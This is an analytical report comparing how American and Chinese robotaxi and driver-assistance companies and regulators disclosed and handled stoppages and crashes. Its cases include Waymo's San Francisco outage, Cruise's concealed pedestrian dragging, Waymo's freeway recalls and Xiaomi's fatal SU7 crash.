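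Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the area that had lost power. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or nearly two per car. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to move the car, although some of those cars were already parked out of the way. Waymo also said that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

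These figures exist partly because, in 2024, California's CPUC required companies to report "stoppage events", which it defined as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo normally claims confidentiality for this data, and it stated in its filing that the release sets no precedent.

The city learned more at a public hearing on 2 March. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

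Waymo apologised, and Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). But its representatives would not tell the hearing how long the cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars each remote worker covered, or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that public safety staff were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

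### What American regulators did

San Francisco could question Waymo but not restrict it. The Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a vote to have the matter "heard and filed", and list no further action.

The state agencies had more power. Six days after the power cut, California's DMV said it was discussing emergency plans with operators and drafting rules to hold remote staff to high standards of safety and responsiveness, according to a reposted news item, Awesome Capital's *California in talks with autonomous vehicle operators over emergency response plans* (2025). In May, the CPUC asked Waymo for its procedures for keeping riders safe during major disruptions.

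On 14 August, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in Northern and Southern California. San Diego's public transport agency had objected, citing the San Francisco power cut and warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trams. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for the cars' safety on the road. But the DMV had approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the power cut, so its decision could not have taken the power cut into account.

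Gioino found that no federal regulation had followed by May. NHTSA's July letter about emergency crews dealt with a related problem but created no new rules.

### How the two responses compare

| | Wuhan | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| First official word on the stopped cars | Within hours, from the police | Within two days, from the mayor |
| Company's explanation | None by 5 September, over five months later | After three days |
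| Cause published | "System failure" only | Yes, a backlog of confirmation requests |
| Operations halted | About four months, then a partial return | Until the next day |
| Effect on rivals | Reported freeze on new permits, about three months | Talks with the DMV about emergency plans |
| Remedy checked by outsiders | City supervised repairs but published no results | CPUC reviewed rider-safety procedures; no published test of the software |

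Waymo explained its stoppage much better than Baidu did. A rival such as Zoox could read why Waymo's cars had stopped and check its own system for the same bottleneck. But Waymo was under pressure to explain, since videos of the cars had spread widely and the mayor had publicly criticised the company the day before. It also disclosed some of the less flattering details only after officials pressed for them, and never disclosed others.

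The difference in causes made it easier for Waymo to be open. Waymo could explain its own part in the San Francisco stoppage while most of the blame fell on the utility, whose fire had started it. Baidu's fault was apparently internal, so an honest account would have been more embarrassing. Waymo did explain an internal fault in its school bus recall, but federal law required that filing. Baidu may also have had less freedom to speak, because the authorities were investigating and had said they would publish the results themselves. That could excuse some weeks of silence, though less so once the cars were carrying passengers again.

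China's response was better in that service was suspended while the cause was still unknown. The available accounts don't show whether Baidu chose to suspend it or the city ordered it, so it isn't clear who deserves the credit. Waymo's quick restart was less reckless than this comparison suggests, because the company already understood the backlog and power had returned to most of the city. Still, Waymo resumed service before announcing any fix, and another large power cut that week could have stranded its cars again.

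The available figures don show which event was larger. San Francisco's figure of 1,593 counts stops, many of which lasted only a few minutes, whereas the police officer's figure of at least 100 in Wuhan counts cars. The nearest equivalent in San Francisco is the 63 retrievals, from 829 cars. Baidu hasn't published how many cars it had on the road in Wuhan that night or how many needed towing, so Wuhan's rate might be higher or lower.

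## What happens after a robotaxi hurts someone or breaks the law?

Police said nobody was hurt in the Wuhan stoppage. When a robotaxi does hit someone, the operator often holds the only complete record, from the car's cameras and sensors. That record may show that the car made the injury worse. How the operator handles it in the first few days is a good test of its reporting culture.

### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

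On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a robotaxi and drove away. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, ran her over and stopped. Welch (2024) reports in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), severely injuring her. Pulling over is usually the safer way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it caused much of the harm.

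Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with officials. The firm found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff intended to play the full video that day to the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's DMV, but a poor internet connection prevented this in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise told the officials that the car had dragged the woman, because staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video, and its first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

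The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits. According to the California State Assembly, these were its permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise then halted its fleet nationwide and recalled 950 cars, changing the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut almost a quarter of its workforce.

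In January 2024, Cruise published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that Cruise had not intentionally deceived them. Ten months later, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel had been frank about Cruise's mistakes but more lenient about its motives. Publishing the firm's findings was still useful, though Cruise also needed to regain California's trust to get its cars back on the road.

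The fines were small for a business that investors had valued at around $30 billion in 2021:

- California's CPUC fined Cruise $112,500.
- NHTSA fined it $1.5 million.
- The Justice Department's agreement added $500,000.

Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it also cited the expense and growing competition. California gave two grounds for the suspension, the danger from the cars and the company's misrepresentation, so honesty might not have saved the permits. But another driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise could correct the dragging with a software change, so an honest account on 3 October would probably have left the company in a much stronger position.

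Signs of the same attitude had appeared before the crash. Executives including GM's general counsel, Craig Glidden, had questioned whether Cruise's processes were robust enough. According to people familiar with the discussions, Vogt dismissed such concerns and told staff to stand up to regulators as Elon Musk does.

### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day, within the five-day deadline. Within a week, NHTSA had opened an investigation and Waymo had published its own account.

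Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before it touched the child. The company estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car's quick braking cut the energy of the impact by more than 80%, because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed.

However, Waymo's comparison starts when the child appears, with the human driver already travelling at the robotaxi's speed. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars outside a school might have slowed much earlier. With a one-second reaction and firm braking, a driver needs about 12 metres to stop from 17 mph but about 6 metres from 10 mph. A robotaxi may react faster than a person, but approaching more slowly also shortens its stopping distance.

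NHTSA said it would examine how Waymo designs its cars to behave near schools at these times of day, including how fast they drive, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is also investigating, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Their findings could settle whether the car should have been going more slowly, which Waymo's estimate cannot do.

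Waymo behaved much better here than Cruise had in 2023, under the same federal reporting scheme and state regulators. But Cruise faced a greater temptation to behave badly, because it had to explain why its car had dragged an injured woman, whereas Waymo could present its crash as one that its technology had made less serious.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's record on freeways was much less impressive. Its robotaxis began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In 2026, they repeatedly drove into lanes closed for roadworks, where workers may stand only a few metres from fast traffic, with cones and signs to protect them.

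The spring figures below come from Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers relayed the autumn figures from a later filing.

| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes or construction zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | Waymo's review began on 20 April |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures |
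| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | New freeway restrictions, then a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October–6 November | 8 | A software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California's freeway bar on 11 November, then a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

That makes at least 24 entries, and Waymo also mentioned "other events" in its spring filing without describing them. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries.

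Waymo's cars missed signs marking the ramps as closed in Phoenix and drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told reporters that his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

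Waymo's response in the spring was fairly good. An internal safety committee met the day after the five entries into closed lanes in Phoenix and the day after the seven in the Bay Area, and restricted freeway driving both times. A separate body, Waymo's Safety Board, decided on a recall on 8 June, and the company's report is dated 12 June (NHTSA, 2026). The public can follow these decisions because recall filings include a chronology. The federal crash-reporting order would not have required Waymo to disclose them, since it does not cover a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing.

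The filing is less helpful about causes. The first version, dated 17 June in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), described the repair only in general terms. On 2 July, Waymo added that it had changed the software to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might be inside one. It had also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered a zone. Both versions leave the "Description of the cause" field blank, so a rival could learn which mistake to test for, but not why Waymo's software had made it.

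Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June, but the repair had not solved the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, police on Highway 280 were driving slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back when a Waymo car tried to pass them. It briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked it. A video of the episode spread widely.

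Waymo updated its software the same day so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. But three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November, according to the second filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, but let it keep running on city streets. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, called the repeated entries into the closures an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers and equipment there (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). The decision supports the earlier point about permits, because the DMV acted within a week of the Burlingame entries and did not have to prove a safety defect or wait for someone to be hurt.

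It was slower to tell the public. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, one of the first reports of the order, appeared on 17 November, six days after the ban took effect.

Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets, which California's order did not require. This counts in its favour, since avoiding freeways makes a taxi slower and less attractive to passengers. But the company waited longer than it had in the spring, when it restricted freeway driving within a day of each cluster of entries. In the autumn, although it had already recalled its cars for much the same problem, it appears to have kept its freeway service running through eight entries in about five weeks, and the main pause came only after a regulator stepped in.

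On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One, which concerns closed lanes, still had no software fix by the end of the month, so the cars stayed off freeways. California's ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. This is a stronger check than Waymo faced after its school bus recall.

The other recall followed a collision. A Waymo car was obeying a police officer's hand signals at a junction when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the resulting fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Its own cars were therefore fixed before the public heard of the problem, but other companies' cars may have had the same weakness in the meantime.

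### Hello in Zhuzhou

The most serious known crash involving a Chinese robotaxi happened on 6 December 2025 in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. A car run by Hello, a Shanghai company best known for shared bicycles, hit two people at a pedestrian crossing. One was trapped underneath until police officers and bystanders lifted the car. A hospital told local media that both were in intensive care, according to The Wire China.

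Hello had entered the robotaxi business only in June 2025, with 3 billion yuan ($422 million) from the battery maker CATL and the financial technology company Ant Group. It planned to have as many as 50,000 robotaxis by 2027. Its trial service in Zhuzhou was weeks old when the crash happened.

A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that Hello had acquired its vehicles from Baidu's Apollo Go but lacked the data, experience and supporting infrastructure to run them safely. The person said Hello had "tried to accomplish in months what took others years". The person also said the road was slippery after cleaning and the car could not stop in time.

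A wet road explains only part of the crash. At 40 km/h, it might lengthen the braking distance from about 9 metres to about 15, but a careful driver would allow for that when approaching a crossing. The car was going too fast for the conditions, perhaps because it failed to detect that the road was wet, or because Hello let it run in conditions for which nobody had tested it. Those faults would need different repairs, and different companies might be responsible for them.

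The authorities suspended Hello's service in Zhuzhou. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu reports that police collected evidence from Hello and commissioned technical tests of the vehicle, and that the service remained suspended. The database's summary gives no test results, though local officials and the injured people may know more.

Hello had not publicly addressed the crash when The Wire China reported on it in early 2026, and it did not answer the publication's questions. Cruise misled regulators, but the published accounts do not suggest that Hello misled anyone in Zhuzhou. Hello may have given the police everything they asked for. But because it told the public nothing, passengers in other cities could not judge whether their own robotaxis might have the same fault.

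The database lists Baidu as the developer of the driving system and Hello as the company that deployed it. Suspending Hello's small service in Zhuzhou made sense if Hello's operation or maintenance was at fault, but if the driving system was at fault, Baidu's own Apollo Go cars could have had the same flaw, and the suspension would not have protected people in Wuhan. Without a published cause, outsiders cannot tell which was at fault.

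Yang Yongping, of the Chinese research firm EqualOcean, told The Wire China that the Zhuzhou crash had made smaller cities less enthusiastic about robotaxis. He expected local governments to become more selective about their partners, which would help companies with established safety records. This gives operators a reason to avoid crashes but little reason to explain them, since a company that makes a detailed admission could lose its next contract.

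### Apollo Go's earlier accidents

An Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan on 7 July 2024. The car started moving when its light turned green, while the pedestrian was reportedly crossing against a red light. The pedestrian suffered minor injuries, and Baidu was reportedly cooperating with the authorities.

The news spread after a resident posted a video of a person lying in front of the car. 刘 found that Wuhan's online message board for residents had by then collected 324 messages about Apollo Go. Some residents complained that its cars stood still at green lights or moved into the middle of a junction on red. Officials of the development zone where it operated replied that the cars were test vehicles still being adjusted, and that the traffic police would regularly raise problems with the company.

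That reply addressed the complaints about traffic but not the collision. It is also an odd defence of a service already selling rides to the public. The pedestrian's red light may settle who was legally to blame, but it doesn't explain why the car moved off with a person in front of it. Human drivers are expected to wait in that situation even on a green light.

Officials did restrain Apollo Go's growth in Wuhan around this time, but apparently because taxi drivers were protesting. Baidu had priced its rides below theirs, and the drivers said they were losing their living. The Wire China reports that the backlash led the city to reduce its support and slowed the service's expansion. A Chinese city's decision to slow a robotaxi company is therefore not always evidence that it puts safety first.

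In August 2025, another Apollo Go car drove into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board, who was unharmed. This is the closest Chinese counterpart to Waymo's trouble with roadworks, but outsiders can learn much more about Waymo's case. Waymo's filings give dates, numbers of cars, internal decisions and at least an outline of the repair. The Chongqing case is known mainly as a single accident. From that alone, outsiders can't tell whether Baidu fixed the fault in all its cars that week or whether other Apollo Go cars came close to driving into other pits.

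### Which cases never became public?

These incidents became public because somebody filmed, investigated or had to report them, so they are not a fair sample of what robotaxis do in either country. The ways incidents become public also differ between the two countries.

Suppose robotaxis injure 20 people a year in each of two countries. In one, a public file lists 18 of the cases. In the other, only four become known, because bystanders filmed them. Counting the known cases could mislead people into thinking the second country's robotaxis are much safer, and reading about the four could mislead them into thinking its companies admit nothing until a video appears. The companies may have hidden some of the other 16 cases and promptly reported others to the police, who did not publish them.

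A Chinese operator that tells city officials about a minor crash within an hour, pays for the victim's treatment and fixes its software may leave no public trace. The well-known Chinese cases therefore tend to leave out good conduct as well as concealment. They also probably overrepresent crashes on busy streets and those with dramatic pictures, such as people lifting a car off a pedestrian.

Companies' own summaries do not supply the missing information. Pony.ai told The Wire China that its vehicles had travelled 60 million km without a major accident, and WeRide reported more than 2,300 days of safe public operation. Without definitions of "major" and "safe", a reader cannot tell whether a pedestrian's broken leg would count against either record.

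The American record has gaps too. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in the spring, and this appears in a federal filing because the company decided to conduct a recall. An operator that quietly fixed a similar fault without a recall might leave little evidence. Cruise's concealment is well known because the DMV heard about the dragging from another agency. Anything another company has successfully hidden, in California or in Hunan, is missing from this comparison.

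Even so, the American system gives outsiders more ways to discover that a company hasn't been fully honest. Cruise dealt with a city, two state agencies and several federal ones, which could compare what it had told each of them. Hello mainly answered to the local authorities in Zhuzhou. They may have investigated just as thoroughly, but the public can't know without seeing their findings.

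## Do driver assistance, delivery vans, trucks and drones show the same pattern?

Only a few companies run robotaxis, so one company's management or one city's politics could explain much of the contrast so far. Driver assistance provides a much larger sample. About 70% of new passenger cars in China had a Level 2 system in 2026, according to Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA is investigating one Tesla system in about 3.2 million cars.

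After a Level 2 crash, companies also have a reason to speak that robotaxi operators don't have, because the human is still the driver. Data showing that the driver looked away or braked late can help clear the company.

### What Xiaomi disclosed

Late on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway near Tongling, in Anhui province, and caught fire. Three university students died. Roadworks had closed the car's lane, and Waymo later had trouble with the same kind of hazard.

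Xiaomi, a phone maker that had been selling cars for about a year, published a statement at midday on the following Tuesday. By then people were widely discussing the crash online (Xu, 2025, *Xiaomi's fatal electric car accident sparks online discussions*). The company released an excerpt of the car's data. The SU7 had been steering itself along its route at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over within about a second, and the car hit the barrier at 97 km/h, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*.

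At 116 km/h, a car travels 32 metres every second and needs almost 100 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction and firm braking. Slowing to 97 km/h removed only about 30% of the car's energy, so the warning evidently came too late for the driver to stop. Xiaomi's data helped the company by showing that a human was in control at the moment of impact, but they also showed that its system had left her very little time.

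Xiaomi's statement came within three days and contained figures that outsiders could examine. But Xiaomi was responding to a national scandal, and it chose which data to release. It also said it could not yet confirm whether the car's doors would have opened. Carscoops relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that police had told one victim's father that the key failed to unlock them after the impact.

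Shen reported in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that Tongling's authorities set up an investigation team and Xiaomi promised to cooperate. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, promised that the company would take responsibility (TechNode, 2025). Orders for the SU7 fell by 55% in April, and Deutsche Bank named the crash as one of several reasons (Fortune, 2025).

In September 2025, less than six months after the crash, China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced that Xiaomi was recalling 116,887 SU7s to update their software. The regulator said that in some extreme conditions the cars' motorway assistance might not recognise a hazard, warn of it or deal with it adequately.

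A second fatal crash, in Chengdu in October 2025, became public in a more familiar way. Police said they suspected drunk driving but did not name the car's model. Bloomberg's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Renews Scrutiny on Door Handle Design* (2025) reported that Chinese media and bystanders' videos suggested the car was an SU7 and showed people failing to open its doors. There was no indication that driver assistance was involved.

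### The rules China already had

The Chinese government had written many of its limits on driver assistance before the Tongling crash, though they look like a response to it. MIIT and the market regulator issued a joint notice on 25 February 2025, a month before the crash, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. The notice filled a gap that Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had pointed out a year earlier in *Research on Management System of L2 Partial Automation Regulations*, which was that China had no mandatory rules for Level 2 systems.

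The guide attached to the notice sets four main duties for carmakers:

- **Advertising:** They may not use product names or marketing that suggest a Level 2 system can drive the car by itself.
- **Attention:** The car must detect when its driver has stopped paying attention. If the driver ignores its warnings, it must bring itself safely to a stop.
- **Testing:** Companies must test in simulation, on closed courses and on real roads. Early in a model's sales, they must also look for unknown risks in supervised trials.
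- **Software updates:** They must file updates with the government, tell owners what will change and get their consent.

The crash gave these duties much more force. On 16 April, MIIT called in nearly 60 carmakers, discussed the accident and told them to test thoroughly and stop exaggerating, Huanqiu reported. Reuters, which saw a transcript, reported that the ministry also told them not to test or improve driver assistance through remote updates to customers' cars without approval. *Stricter Controls Imposed on Marketing of Smart Driving Cars* (Li, 2025) quotes a teacher in Tianjin, a former admirer of the SU7, who called carmakers' advertising "nothing but lies".

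A draft notice from August 2025 went further. It would stop carmakers from letting anyone switch off driver monitoring, and the market regulator would investigate weak monitoring as a possible defect. A mandatory national standard for Level 2 systems followed in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The draft released for comment in April kept the driver responsible while the system is running, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026).

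Chinese officials also receive some information that NHTSA does not routinely collect. Under the notice's annex on reporting, a carmaker must report a crash within 48 hours, or within 24 if it causes casualties or a major public reaction. Every quarter, the carmaker must report how many of its cars have Level 2 systems and how many hours and kilometres those systems have driven. The reports include cases where a system failed or reached its limits without a crash, which are close to the near misses that Reason wanted organisations to study. The annex does not provide for publishing any of this.

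### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The first widely known American death involving driver assistance came in May 2016, when Joshua Brown's Tesla hit a lorry while using Autopilot, the company's basic Level 2 system. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former NHTSA safety adviser complained that Brown's death did not prompt the government to act, and linked automated driving and driver assistance to at least 25 more deaths in the United States over the following years.

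NHTSA opened a broad investigation of Autopilot in 2021. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency reviewed 956 crashes and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall eight weeks later, according to the agency's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse and sent the cars a software update with stronger warnings.

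By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is much less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query after learning of at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When the agency's testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). There was similar doubt about whether Waymo's school bus recall had worked.

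### Full Self-Driving in fog and glare

Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers through city streets and obeys traffic lights. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. A low sun can blind a camera, so Tesla wrote software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes how that software performed in crashes involving glare, dust and similar conditions. In the cases the agency reviewed, the software did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA counted nine such incidents, one of them fatal, and is examining six more.

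The dates raise doubts about Tesla's reporting. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it to NHTSA until 27 June 2024, seven months later. Tesla may have learned of the death late, as Ford did with its BlueCruise crashes, or it may have known and delayed, and either would be worrying. Tesla began developing an improved detection system the day after it reported the crash. By its analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

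Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks some may have gone unreported. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that the agency then had three FSD investigations open, including one into Tesla's crash reporting. The third concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reported that NHTSA knew of 58 such incidents when it opened that investigation in October 2025.

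On 2 July 2026, the agency demanded that Tesla provide its monthly mileage in each driving mode, records of every relevant crash, and everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)). The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a safety benefit in the sensor the company was removing, though the document is not public. In August, the agency gave Tesla six more weeks, until 23 September, to answer eight of the questions, including those on the document and the crashes (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). When the agency granted the extension, more than 32 months had passed since the fatal crash without a recall.

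The public can follow the American case in detail because NHTSA posts its letters, deadlines and interim findings. Chinese officials and Xiaomi arrived at the SU7 recall in a fraction of the time, but there appears to be no comparable public record of how they did so.

### Names and safety statistics

A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive, according to a news report cited in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026). That case concerned one company in one state, while China's rule on product names applied to every carmaker in the country from the start. When Markey and fellow Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA in June 2026, Tesla was still using the name "Full Self-Driving" to sell a system that needs constant supervision.

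The senators also criticized the statistics Tesla uses to promote FSD. Its finance chief had reportedly called a car using the system "10x safer" than one driven by a human. According to the letter, Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, then compared that number with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which includes many milder crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is older and has less safety equipment.

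Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control eight seconds before a crash, Tesla's figures leave that crash out. Some crashes may also destroy the equipment that would have reported them.

The letter adds that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of the crashes it reports under NHTSA's order. Chinese companies such as Baidu are therefore not the only ones to publish favourable statistics that outsiders cannot check.

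### How long did binding action take?

China looks very fast only if we count from the Xiaomi crash. It had a recall within six months of that crash and will have a mandatory standard after 21 months. But a young man had already died in a car with driver assistance in Hebei province in January 2016, four months before Brown's death. His Tesla hit a road sweeper, and his family said Autopilot was on.

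| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First known death | May 2016 | January 2016 |
| National deadlines for reporting Level 2 crashes | June 2021, after 5 years | February 2025, after 9 years |
| Recall of Tesla's Autopilot | December 2023, after 7½ years | January 2024, after 8 years |
| Mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems | None | January 2027, after almost 11 years |

By this measure, the United States was quicker to collect reports and slightly quicker to get a recall. Tesla's Chinese recall of about 1.6 million cars came less than four weeks after the American one and concerned the same weakness, so Chinese drivers probably benefited from NHTSA's investigation.

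China moved faster once the Tongling crash became a scandal. The victims were students, the carmaker was a household name, and pictures of the burnt car spread nationwide. Officials already had a new notice to enforce and applied it to the whole industry. American regulators have mostly pursued one manufacturer at a time, so a rival with a similar fault may not be told to fix it.

### Delivery vans

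China has far more driverless delivery vehicles on its roads than the United States. ChinaTalk's *Is China Cooking Waymo?* reported that more than 6,000 were in use by the end of 2024, and the number has probably grown considerably since. Companies such as Neolix, Zelos and Meituan use them to carry parcels and food. ChinaTalk found no comparable fleet on American roads, and companies such as Nuro were still running pilots. It estimated that 3,000 to 5,000 delivery robots were using American sidewalks.

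Delivery vans and pavement robots pose very different dangers. A one-tonne van at 40 km/h has 320 times the kinetic energy of a 50-kilogram robot at 10 km/h. The robots can still trip people or block a wheelchair, but they are unlikely to kill anyone they hit.

Chinese cities license delivery vans in much the same way as robotaxis. Xiamen's draft rules for 2026 cover vehicles that carry people or goods. The city's industry and transport bureaus share the decisions with the traffic police, who also handle crashes and compile the statistics. Shanghai's draft rules provide for a city platform that monitors test vehicles and collects their data. City officials should therefore be able to learn when a van hits someone.

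The public has fewer ways to learn about problems with delivery vans than with robotaxis. A van has no passenger to film a failure or keep calling customer service, and no national file lists van crashes or the penalties that followed. Although thousands of vans have been deployed, the public record is too small to judge how safe they are or how strictly cities police them. In the US, by contrast, NHTSA's reporting order covers automated delivery vehicles on the road, though probably not pavement robots, which are not motor vehicles.

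### Trucks and drones

Trucks began running without drivers sooner in the US than in China. Aurora runs driverless trucks in Texas under the state's light rules, with remote staff who advise but do not drive. Like robotaxi operators, it must report crashes to NHTSA. China's Ministry of Transport said in its 2023 guidelines that automated freight vehicles should in principle carry a safety officer, and OECD's *China’s AI-Driven Vehicles Face Safety Scrutiny* described trucks there as still running with safety drivers in June 2025. Shanghai has heavy trucks in demonstration operation, and China's 2026 standard for automated driving will cover light to heavy trucks, according to USITO's *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle*. China's caution seems sensible given that a truck run by TuSimple, which had operations in both countries, swerved into a concrete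 barrier on an American motorway in April 2022. TuSimple blamed human error, but an IEEE Spectrum article lists the crash among those caused by faulty software.

Aviation authorities regulate drones, and in both countries they are used to approving aircraft before they fly. In the United States, a company generally needs an air carrier certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to deliver parcels by drone. In China, a national regulation in force since January 2024 requires airworthiness approval for medium and large drones, and in 2023 the aviation authority certified a passenger aircraft that has no pilot on board and is supervised by staff on the ground. Under the FAA's rules for small drones, the remote pilot has ten days to report a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property. Drone pilots can also report near misses confidentially to a system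 run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. China also has a confidential reporting system for aviation, but neither country has a similar system for robotaxi company staff.

### Which robotaxi findings hold?

The gap between what Chinese officials know and what the public knows is at least as wide for driver assistance as for robotaxis. The United States has better public records on both, but its main weakness is also the same for both, since neither Tesla's driver-assistance recall nor Waymo's robotaxi recall reliably ended the problem it was meant to fix.

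The contrast between US and Chinese companies reverses in driver assistance. Among robotaxi companies, Waymo explained its San Francisco stoppage in three days, while Baidu stayed silent about Wuhan. But Xiaomi also took three days, and Tesla has kept the details of its crashes confidential for years. Judging by driver assistance alone, Chinese companies might seem more open. Xiaomi sells cars to the public and had to reassure buyers, whereas Baidu's most important audience in Wuhan was the city that issued its permits.

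Permits matter as much here as they do for robotaxis. No American agency issues a permit for FSD, and millions of people already own cars that can use it, so NHTSA has to build a case for a recall. Carmakers in China need MIIT's approval for their next model, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate.

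## Do the differences come from national culture, the rules or the company?

The contrast between Xiaomi and Tesla shows that nationality alone can't explain which companies speak after a failure. Researchers were arguing about a broader version of this question before the Wuhan and San Francisco stoppages, mostly citing disasters in other industries.

### The case that China is more dangerous

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley make the best-known argument in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China because the state censors bad news, mishandles crises and pushes new technology too fast.

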